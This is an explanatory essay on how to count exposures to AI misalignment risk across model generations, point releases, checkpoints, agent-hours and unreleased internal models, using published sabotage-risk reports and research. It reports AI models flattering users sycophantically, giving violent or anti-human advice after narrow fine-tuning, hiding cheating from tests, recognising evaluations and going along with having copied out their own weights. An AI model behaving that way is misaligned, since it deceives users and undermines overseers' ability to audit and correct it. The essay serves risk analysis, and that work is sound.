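# Counting Exposures to AI Misalignment Risk: Releases, Checkpoints, Running Copies and Models Still in Service

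## What is an exposure, and why does the choice of unit change the total?

Misalignment risk is the chance of serious harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers and users, for example by copying itself to an outside server because this helps it finish a task. In misuse, by contrast, a person sets out to do harm and the AI system helps, for example by explaining how to break into a server. The extreme form of misalignment is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, the catastrophe that the economist Gan (2026) models in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

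The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT), release several models a year, test others internally and run a great many copies at once. If each release, internal test and running copy carries a small chance of serious misaligned behaviour, the chance over a year depends on how many of them there are. One analyst may count new models and another hours of use, so they can reach very different estimates from the same evidence.

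An exposure is one occasion, or one stretch of time or use, when the harm could occur. The hazard is the probability of the harm per exposure, given that it has not yet happened. Cumulative risk is the probability that the harm happens at least once over all the exposures counted.

### Adding up small chances

To get cumulative risk from hazards, it is easiest to work out the chance that nothing goes wrong. With a hazard of h1 on the first exposure, the chance of getting through it is 1 − h1. Having got through it, the chance of getting through the second is 1 − h2. Multiplying these gives the chance of getting through both, and the same goes for any number of exposures, so

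P = 1 − (1 − h1)(1 − h2)…(1 − hn)

For small hazards 1 − h is almost the same as e^(−h), and multiplying exponentials means adding exponents, which gives a handier version:

P ≈ 1 − exp(−(h1 + h2 + … + hn))

When the sum is small, it is only slightly higher than P. In Gan's worked example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. A larger sum can exceed 1, so it can't be read as a probability. For example, Gan also considers a 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a summed hazard of about 1.386.

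*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to AI systems. It defines "aggregate risk" as one minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries that users send to a model, where p is the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour. The paper uses this formula to explain why a behaviour can be absent from tests before release and still appear afterwards. For example, if the chance is 1 in 100,000 on every query, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching the behaviour, while a million customer queries have a better than 99.99% chance of producing it at least once.

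### Things one might count

A generation is a model that comes out of a new large training run or brings a large gain in capability. GPT-4 met both criteria relative to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* separates pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, from the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that later draw out what the model can do. OpenAI tracks pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has not seen (log-perplexity, where lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4.

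The two halves of that definition can give different counts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, uses the same chart to argue that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from the later stages of training. Counting by pretraining gains would therefore give hardly any new generations in that period, while counting by capability would give several. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its set of unseen text is small. Capability can also jump quickly. The blog post *over eight months of progress in two* compares two Anthropic models released two months apart in 2026, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. It puts the gap at about 8 points,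 a gain that had previously taken around six months, though its author read the scores off a graph by eye.

A point release is an updated model within a generation, with or without a new name. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which followed Fable 5 on 1 September 2026, is a point release by its version number. A small change in version number can accompany a large change in the model. R&D World reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a test of scientific computer work, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5.

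A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, which the company may test or use internally whether or not it is ever sold. Outsiders rarely see checkpoints. The closest thing to a public example is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He wrote that the company had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, benchmark scores for unreleased models. He did not say which of them, if any, were checkpoints saved partway through training.

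A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. Thousands can run at once from the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. An agent here is a copy that works through a task with tools, taking many actions on its own. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, for Reuters, gives the same figure.

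An agent-hour is one copy working for one hour. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct, ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. However, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same research that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a human to reply, so a one-hour session may include only twelve minutes of work.

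### One year of an example developer

The figures in this example are illustrative. In one year, an invented developer makes 2 generations. It makes 8 public releases, including the 2 generations, and uses 24 checkpoints internally, including the 8 releases. It also runs an average of 30,000 agents, a figure based on Anthropic's number, for a total of 262.8 million agent-hours over the 8,760 hours of the year.

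Now suppose that its misalignment risk for the year is 0.2%, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic and not an estimate for any company. Spread evenly, that is 0.1% for each of the 2 generations, 0.025% for each of the 8 releases, 0.0083% for each of the 24 checkpoints, or 7.6 in a trillion for each agent-hour. Putting any of these rates back into the formula with its own count gives 0.2% again, to within rounding.

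The new rate is the old rate times the old count, divided by the new count. Going from generations to releases, that is 0.1% × 2 ÷ 8 = 0.025%. (The exact method takes a root of the survival probability and gives 0.02501%, a negligible difference at this size.) The definition of an hour doesn't change the total either, so long as the developer uses the same one in the rate and the count. If only a fifth of its agents' hours are real work, there are 52.6 million working hours in the year at a hazard of 38 in a trillion each, and the total is still 0.2%.

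Multiplying a rate for one unit by a count of another gives the wrong total. Suppose a developer's safety team judges that each generation carries a 0.1% risk, covering everything from its first checkpoint to its last hour of use. A colleague reads this as "0.1% per model", sees 8 models on the release page, and gets 0.8%. Another, who includes internal checkpoints and so counts 24 models, gets 2.4%.

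| Unit | Count in the year | Hazard per unit that gives 0.2% | Total at 0.1% per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Public release | 8 | 0.025% | 0.8% |
| Checkpoint in internal use | 24 | 0.0083% | 2.4% |
| Agent-hour | 262.8 million | 7.6 in a trillion | practically certain |

(All figures are illustrations.)

The figures in the last column differ because the other two people counted the later releases and the checkpoints again, although the team's 0.1% already included them. The difference doesn't reflect any new information about the models.

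The same mistake can also make the total too low. Applying a rate of 0.0083% per checkpoint to 2 generations gives 0.017%, which is twelve times too low. I would guess this is more dangerous in practice, because a small, reassuring number is much easier to accept than the absurd one in the agent-hour row.

### When the unit matters

Any of the rows would do if the developer measured its risk in one unit, kept to that unit and had another year exactly like the last. In practice, years differ, mostly because the counts grow, and at very different speeds.

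Suppose the next year again brings 2 generations, but 16 public releases instead of 8 and 300,000 agents instead of 30,000. The risk stays at 0.2% if the old rate per generation holds, doubles to 0.4% if the old rate per release holds, and rises to 2% if the old rate per agent-hour holds. All three rates fit the first year's total, so that total can't be used to choose between them. The choice depends on whether one thinks the danger comes from making a new kind of model, changing a model, or letting models act.

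Tenfold growth is plausible. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from a company filing that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Value at list price is a poor stand-in for hours, since a more expensive model or an agent that does more per hour also raises it. But if the example developer's agent-hours did grow 250-fold at a fixed hazard per hour, the hazards would sum to 0.5 and the yearly risk would be 39%, while counting generations would still give 0.2%. Generations defined by capability can also come faster. ETV Bharat reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and twice as many capability jumps in a year would raise the example developer's yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.4%.

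Extrapolating a rate from a small count to a large one is hard even within a single unit. Jones and colleagues use only queries, and they assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is good accuracy for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty. A developer's own tests also tend to differ from what its customers ask, and for misalignment the relevant situations may be ones that no tester thought of.

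Dependence between exposures can also make the total wrong. The product formula allows for dependence, because each hazard is conditional on no harm so far, but it needs the right hazard at each step, and people usually use the same one every time. Suppose the 0.1% is the chance that a generation has a harmful disposition in its weights, which all copies share, and that such a disposition would always show itself on the first release. If the first release causes no harm, three further releases with the same disposition have zero hazard. The total for the generation is 0.1%, whereas a naive count of four releases gives 0.4%. Real updates change a model somewhat, so the total for point releases probably lies between 0.1% and 0.4%. Copies that run side by side raise the same difficulty.

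### Danger per step and danger per month

Gan divides the danger into step hazard, which arises whenever a developer trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and state hazard, which builds up for as long as the model exists and people use it. Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work, and also cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), who similarly distinguish risk that accrues with progress from risk that accrues with time.

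Gan's paper asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on the monthly hazard (the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests 1% per company as an example) and a limit on how far development falls behind schedule. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, on a scale from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The state hazard per month at that capability is h(F), and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

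If we ignore safety knowledge for now, the total hazard over the climb from 0 to 1 has two parts. The state part is h(F) times the months the developer spends at each level, added up over the levels. The step part is k(F) added up over the levels, and it does not depend on time. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, while a pause stops step hazard for as long as it lasts but state hazard keeps accumulating.

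Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's 75% probability of catastrophe over an 18-month climb in capability and, as a modelling choice, splits the summed hazard of 1.386 equally between step and state. If the developer went half as fast, with no more protection at each level of capability, the state half would double, raising the sum to 2.08 and the probability to 87.5%. That calculation is only an illustration using Gan's figures, and it omits the safety research that a slowdown is meant to allow. Gan includes that research in modelling a 12-month pause at the start. The pause adds only 0.018 of state hazard, because the early model is not very dangerous, and the knowledge gained cuts all later hazard to 36% of what it was, so the probability falls to 40%.

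The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce it, so it is not evidence that a pause would work that well. Gan says the scenario's numbers are not estimates. The 75% is also at the high end. Gan cites forecasters who put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

For choosing a unit, the structure of Gan's model is more useful than its numbers. Step hazard depends on how much capability increases, so a developer faces the same step hazard whether it makes a given increase in two releases or eight. State hazard depends on months at a given capability, and the equation has no term for the number of copies running. Gan's unit of use is therefore close to a model-month, meaning one model in service for one month, and running ten times as many agents would not change the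 count. That is a large assumption, and readers who think the danger comes from what individual agents do will reject it.

Risk also varies from month to month. In Gan's scenario, the monthly hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Assuming the opening rate held for 18 months would give a risk of about 8%, while the true figure in the scenario is 75%.

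Suppose the example developer's 0.2% risk is half step risk, from making the 2 generations, and half state risk, from running the 30,000 agents for a year. If it took two years over the same 2 generations, with the same fleet and no gain in safety knowledge, the step risk would stay at 0.1% and the state risk would double to 0.2%, for a total of 0.3%. Counting only generations would give 0.2%, and counting only agent-hours would give 0.4%.

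## Does a point release, checkpoint or fine-tuned variant count as a new exposure?

In the example above, four releases of one generation carry a total risk of between 0.1% and 0.4%, depending on how updates affect the model's disposition, its built-in tendency to behave in a certain way.

At one extreme, the extra training behind a point release does not change the model's disposition, so the release adds no new chance that the developer has made something harmful. At the other extreme, the training replaces the disposition entirely, so the release carries as much risk as the original model did and should count as a full exposure. The same reasoning applies to a checkpoint that the developer puts to use and to a fine-tuned variant, which the developer or someone else makes by training an existing model further.

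### The redraw model

A simple model covers the ground in between. Think of training the first model as a draw from a large collection of possible dispositions, 0.1% of which are harmful, and suppose that a harmful one always leads to harm once the model is in use. Each later update has a probability d, the redraw probability, of drawing again. Otherwise it keeps its predecessor's disposition. The first model always makes a draw and each of the other n − 1 makes one with probability d, so n models make on average 1 + (n − 1)d draws. With a hazard of h per draw, each update adds a hazard of d × h, and the cumulative risk is

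P = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − dh)^(n − 1) ≈ h × [1 + (n − 1)d]

The example developer uses 24 models in a year. The left half of the table treats them as a single line of descent. The right half divides them into the developer's 2 generations and assumes that a new generation is always a fresh draw, which gives 2 + 22d draws.

| Redraw probability d | Draws, one line | Total risk | Draws, two generations | Total risk |
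|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.33% | 4.2 | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.2% | 13 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 24 | 2.4% | 24 | 2.4% |

(All figures are illustrations, with a hazard of 0.1% per draw.)

For a developer whose every update produces a new disposition, 2.4% is the right answer, although earlier it resulted from a mistake with units. Nobody has measured d, and the 0.1 in the table was chosen only for convenience. The total is quite sensitive to d, though. In a single line of 24 models, a d of 1 in 23, or about 4%, would double the risk.

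The redraw probability also determines how far evidence about an old model applies to its successor. A year of service without trouble is evidence in the new model's favour if the update almost certainly kept the old model's disposition, but it is little evidence if the update probably replaced it. A developer who counts a string of releases as one exposure therefore makes the same assumption as one who relies on last year's safety tests, which is that updates keep the model's disposition.

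d may differ from trait to trait. Monthly updates can change a chatbot's tone while its willingness to deceive users stays the same. Only changes in traits like willingness to deceive affect the total.

### An update that kept its name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users under the old name. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

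OpenAI had tested several changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. One added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and has since called that the wrong decision.

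A count of model names would have missed this update. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the one name covered at least six models.

One bad update among those five is not a good reason to set d at about 0.2, because the others also changed the model's personality, on purpose, and sycophancy isn't the trait that matters most here. Anthropic (2025), in a pilot report on the risk that its own models might sabotage its work, counts sycophancy as a form of misalignment but leaves it out of the analysis because it is so far from catastrophe. The way the bad update came about is still relevant, because several small changes that passed their tests individually added up to a change in character that none of the tests was designed to detect.

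The withdrawal also shows that a developer who keeps the old weights can return to the old disposition, so a bad redraw need not last. The exposure during the days before the withdrawal still counts.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The sycophantic GPT-4o was an accident, but researchers have also changed models' dispositions deliberately, with much worse results. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on answers containing insecure code, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. In some replies, the retrained GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). This effect is called emergent misalignment.

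According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code framed as teaching material, so insecure code by itself was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model learns from the context what sort of assistant would hand over such code, and then behaves like that assistant everywhere. Another is that the training strengthens a villainous persona the model picked up in pretraining. Researchers have not settled on either explanation.

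Since then, other groups have produced the effect with wrong advice on many subjects, with reinforcement learning in which a model learned to cheat on harmless tasks, and with data in which every example looks innocuous. It has also appeared in production reinforcement learning, which is much closer to how a company prepares an ordinary release. The change to the model can be tiny. Much of this work uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, and Domingues and colleagues report that even the smallest possible add-on is enough.

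How often these models misbehave depends heavily on how it is measured. In the usual method, from Betley and colleagues, another language model grades each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent replies that are misaligned. The question sets are small, ranging from fewer than ten questions to around fifty. When other researchers graded the same replies with a different judge or threshold, the rate shifted substantially, so one model can have several valid rates.

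Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark for this. They fine-tuned 8 open-weight models on each of 13 data sets known to cause the effect, then tested each resulting model on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and anti-human sentiment. They dropped test items from the same subject area as the training data, because a model trained to write insecure code will naturally write malware, and that wouldn't be evidence of a broader disposition. Two models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. Insecure code, for example, tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, whereas wrong advice produces models that give harmful recommendations.

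Twelve of the 13 data sets also had a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. The bad data sets reliably changed the model's disposition, while the controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. This result is the closest thing in the literature to a measurement of d for ordinary fine-tuning. It suggests that d is low, meaning that a short round of training on decent material mostly leaves the disposition unchanged.

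There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the controls. First, Domingues and colleagues ran each training once, with a single random seed, so their results can't show whether the same update would come out differently on another attempt, which is the variation a redraw probability describes. Second, harmful data may not look harmful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but the most upvoted answers also caused some, though less, and a developer would have had no reason to suspect that data.

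Zhang and colleagues also found that in most cases misalignment grew as the model fitted its narrow training data more closely. That suggests d depends on how much training an update involves as well as on what the training contains, so a long reinforcement-learning run probably has a higher d than a brief update.

### What survives an update

Some of a model's earlier behaviour appears to persist after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues gave the pretrained model, before it was trained to follow instructions, the same questions as the misaligned models. They scored all the replies for harmlessness and compared the scores question by question. The correlation averaged about 0.3. It was statistically significant for three of five misaligned models on 1,414 everyday questions, for six of seven on 320 questions about harmful topics, and for none of 16 on a set of only 24 questions.

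A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. A second test used the model's internal activity while it read a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, to predict how harmless its reply would be afterwards. This explained between 20% and 50% of the variation. So some of the original model's behaviour carries over, but much of it changes. The typical score of a misaligned model usually differed from that of the pretrained model it came from, and the same starting model ended up with different scores when fine-tuned on different data.

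These numbers can't be used as an estimate of 1 − d, because they describe which questions go badly within a model, while the redraw model depends on whether a rare and serious tendency passes from one version to the next. They are still evidence against both extremes, since d = 0 and d = 1 would each predict a much cleaner result.

Traits can also pass between models through training data. Zhang and colleagues used human-written answers partly to avoid subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text that another model wrote. Developers routinely train on text from other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. If traits spread this way at scale, even a new generation is not a completely fresh draw, and the right half of the table overstates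 the risk at low values of d.

Separate draws may also resemble each other for reasons other than inheritance, because independent attempts to change a model can go wrong in related ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three variants of one small Qwen model, each trained independently on harmful examples from a narrow field. Earlier work had found similar patterns of internal activity behind the misbehaviour of such models. Here, undoing the contribution of five attention heads (small components that move information between words) in each variant reduced its misalignment by more than undoing that of five random heads.

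That matters for the total because the formula treats every redraw as independent. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of the 0.1% hazard comes from a flaw in the developer's training method, which all 24 models would share, and half from chance in each run. The total would then be about 1.2% instead of 2.4%, even if every update redraws. If the whole hazard came from the shared flaw, the total would be 0.1%, the same as for a single model. A shared flaw would still be bad for the developer, because every model would have it.

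### Where Anthropic drew the line in 2025

Anthropic had to make a practical decision about d in its pilot report, finished in October 2025. The report estimates the risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It analyses Claude Opus 4 in detail and concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. Anthropic had released three newer models by the time the report came out, and it decided that the conclusions covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

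The reason for being so careful, Anthropic writes, is that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so an argument about one model does not automatically extend to a similar successor. It lists circumstances that would put a future model outside the argument unless further investigation brought it back in. The main ones are these:

- Anthropic deploys a newly fine-tuned model widely, inside or outside the company, without an audit of its alignment. The exception is a very small "patch" on top of a model it has already evaluated, which must use less than 5% of that model's fine-tuning compute and which Anthropic does not expect to change its alignment.
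- The new model reasons better than Opus 4 by at least as much as the best models improved in three months of early 2025.
- It went through at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning as the previous covered model, or its pretraining brought gains equal to a fivefold increase in compute.
- A new method cuts the failure rate on any of the sabotage tests to less than half of Opus 4's.
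- An updated audit turns up worrying new behaviour.
- Fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of what the model does in a setting where it could cause harm, or a major government comes to rely on it for high-stakes decisions.

In the redraw model, a tiny patch counts as d ≈ 0, and any larger change may be a redraw until an audit suggests otherwise. The audit doesn't have to be a full one. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic ran a lighter set of tests, including one in which a model tries to carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and found no major new reason for concern. Anthropic also expected Opus 4.1 to behave very similarly to Opus 4 because of how it was built, though it redacted some details of the comparison.

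Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell outside the scope for reasons that had little to do with a worse disposition. Sonnet 4.5 had new capabilities, and both models were better at noticing when they were being tested, which weakens any audit. Anthropic describes both as progress on alignment training. The scope therefore reflects the limits of Anthropic's evidence, and a model outside it may well be safer than Opus 4. The list above includes conditions on disposition, ability and surroundings. The last of these could put Opus 4 itself out of scope even if its weights never changed.

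The thresholds use different baselines, which matters over a long series of updates. The reasoning condition compares each model with Opus 4. The fivefold condition compares it with the previous covered model, so three successive models could each use four times as many episodes as the one before without reaching the limit, even though the third would use 64 times as many as the starting model. The reasoning condition would probably catch such a model first. The 5% exception looks safer against this gradual accumulation because it applies only to patches on a model that Anthropic has evaluated, so a second patch on top of an unevaluated first one would not qualify.

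Anthropic repeated most of the list in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February for Claude Opus 4.6, with that model as the new point of comparison. It kept the 5% figure but now asks for "good reason" to expect no substantial change in behaviour, which is a little stricter than merely not expecting one. (The compute thresholds in company policies and laws are a separate matter, which comes later.)

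METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that Opus 4.1 falls within the report's scope, that sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is low, and that this would hold for other models that meet the conditions. METR saw the redacted text and additional evidence, and its agreement on Opus 4.1 rests in part on information that the public can't see. It could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute went into each model than into the last.

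METR was less satisfied with the audit on which the whole scheme depends. It thought Opus 4 could have learned during training to hide misaligned goals, or to recognise a test, without any visible reasoning, and that Anthropic had been too confident in ruling this out. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities, and did not change its overall verdict. But new models come into scope through the same audit. If the audit cannot detect some kind of misalignment, it will miss it in every covered successor too, and a finding of "no new exposure" will mean only that none was detected.

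In its review, METR also asked Anthropic for details of a "deceptive AI" persona that the company had seen in early snapshots of Opus 4, and of how it had dealt with the problem. The disposition changed between checkpoints within a single training run, which is some evidence for a d above zero during training, at least early on. A test on a pre-release snapshot may therefore not describe the model that customers get.

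### Could many small updates drift?

The redraw model assumes that each new draw is as dangerous as the last. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, has raised the hypothesis that a model may drift towards misalignment over a long run of modifications, even if no single one does much. If so, the assumption would be false.

The effect could be large. Suppose the hazard of a fresh draw starts at 0.1% and grows by 10% with each update. With d = 0.1, the total risk across the 24 models is then about 1%, instead of the 0.33% in the table. With d = 1, it is 8.5% instead of 2.4%. These figures are illustrations, and nobody knows whether the growth rate is 10%, zero or negative.

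Random changes alone would not produce drift, since they would make a model better about as often as worse. Drift requires repeated pressure toward worse behaviour that the developer's tests miss. The tests themselves could create that pressure. If a developer trains away the misbehaviour it sees and releases the versions that pass, the misbehaviour most likely to remain after many rounds is the kind the tests don't detect. METR describes a version of this for Opus 4. Anthropic's training may have rewarded the model for cheating on tasks and, by penalising the cheating Anthropic caught, may also have taught the model to be careful about revealing it. METR called this one of the most concrete stories for how the model could be misaligned and better than expected at hiding it, but still considered the model's limited capabilities strong evidence against it.

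Some of Anthropic's later measurements are consistent with this account. Anthropic reports that models have become more likely to remark that they may be in a test. It also reports that, compared with earlier models, Mythos 5 reasoned more during training about how it would be graded, and its written reasoning is harder to follow. None of these changes is harmful in itself, but all of them make a bad disposition harder to detect.

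The audits, however, don't show a steady decline. Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, but better than every other earlier Claude model. In 2025 Anthropic noted that Opus 4's alignment was still improving rapidly when training stopped, and that Sonnet 4, which received more alignment training, came out better aligned. Drift can also build up only while each model is trained from the one before. A new pretraining run at least partly interrupts it, and so does returning to older weights, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

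This reassurance comes from the developer's own tests, which would miss the worrying kind of drift. Better scores are strong evidence against a drift towards open misbehaviour but only weak evidence against a drift towards hidden misbehaviour. It would help to compare many versions on a test that the developer has never used to choose or train a model.

### Same weights, different opportunities

Some products have different names and let people do different things, but have identical or nearly identical weights. For these, it helps to split the hazard into the chance that the weights carry a harmful disposition and the chance that using the model creates an opportunity for that disposition to cause harm.

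Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the clearest case. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Mythos 5 goes to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. Fable 5 is on general release with extra safeguards, mainly classifiers, programs that scan requests for topics such as hacking and biological weapons. In Anthropic's own apps, when a request triggers a classifier, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Anthropic treats Fable 5's overall behaviour as a mixture of both models' behaviour.

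Counting names gives two new models. Counting dispositions gives one draw, because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and the Opus 4.8 part of the mixture was already in service. What Fable 5 adds is opportunity, and how much that matters depends on how easily a bad disposition would show itself. Say there is a 0.1% chance that the shared weights carry one. If it would cause harm through the partners' use 10% of the time, and independently through public use 10% of the time, then Mythos 5 alone carries a risk of 0.01% and the two together carry 0.019%, nearly double. If both figures are 90%, Mythos 5 alone carries 0.09% and the pair 0.099%, so the second product adds very little. (Again, these are illustrations.)

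Anthropic structured its assessment the same way, first assessing the disposition of Mythos 5 and then considering two routes to harm created by Fable 5's general release. A model might undermine research inside other AI companies, or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic concluded that the overall alignment risk remained very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The safeguards reduce the opportunity for harm somewhat, but Anthropic designed them mostly against misuse. In a test with the safeguards on, requests fell back to Opus in more than half of the conversations, but the testers were trying to elicit misuse. In everyday work, Mythos 5 presumably answers a much larger share of requests.

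Fine-tuned variants do have different weights, if only slightly. For each production model, Anthropic also makes a version that refuses far fewer requests, to measure what the model could do if misused. Anthropic put such a variant of Opus 4.6 through its automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another across many scenarios. The audit found no legible sign that the variant was deliberately underperforming on tests, but it found modest increases in measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage, all still within the very low range of recent models. The variant was also significantly more willing to go along with a system prompt in which it had already copied its weights out of the company. The training was meant to change refusals but also shifted several other traits a little, which looks like a mild form of the extreme effect seen in the experiments on emergent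 misalignment.

However, this variant has fewer opportunities for sabotage than the model it came from. Anthropic uses it mainly for safety testing, and generally not in Claude Code, its tool for programming agents, or in other roles with similar opportunities. Even if its disposition is slightly worse, it may well add less risk than the ordinary Opus 4.6 because it has far fewer chances to act on that disposition. A count that gives both models the same weight would miss this difference.

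Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for classified government work, is the harder case. The version in the February report is Claude Sonnet 4.5, lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in those settings. It cooperated significantly more often with requests that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended, but measures of deception and sabotage showed little or no change. This evidence suggests that the disposition that matters for misalignment carried over from Sonnet 4.5, so Claude Gov adds hardly any new draw.

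Claude Gov's opportunities are a separate question. Anthropic judges that governments probably give models more limited powers than it does, but it has limited visibility into how governments use them, which it says makes realistic testing before deployment harder. It ran only the behavioural part of its audit on both variants, reasoning that light fine-tuning would leave most of the earlier evidence intact. For Claude Gov, this amounts to assuming a low d in the setting where Anthropic is least able to check it.

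## Do models that are never released count?

Claude Gov and Fable 5 at least have names outsiders can look up. A model that stays inside the company may have no product name, release date or public documentation, so a count of releases leaves it out. It can still act against its developer's intentions, and it may have far more access to sensitive systems than any customer would give it.

Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, each time it releases a model, so a model it never releases doesn't get one. Its February 2026 Risk Report partly fills this gap by assessing the company's activities as a whole, including the models it runs only internally. The report's sabotage analysis, though, concentrates on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff used most, and covers a few other models briefly. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to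 six months.

Models that do go on sale also start out inside. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 to its own staff before customers, as it does with its other frontier models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, write that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Six weeks is 1,008 hours. If the example developer moved all of its 30,000 agents to a new model six weeks before release, they would put in about 30 million agent-hours, more than a tenth of the year's total, before anyone outside could add the model to a list. (This is an illustration, like every later figure for the example developer.)

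### Anthropic's Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes two internal models under placeholder names. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even among its own staff (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's employees use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but the company has no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

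Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it leads by only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. The gap is wider on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which probably lowers that model's score. thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't bother giving Model 2 broad general skills, because it was meant for internal work.

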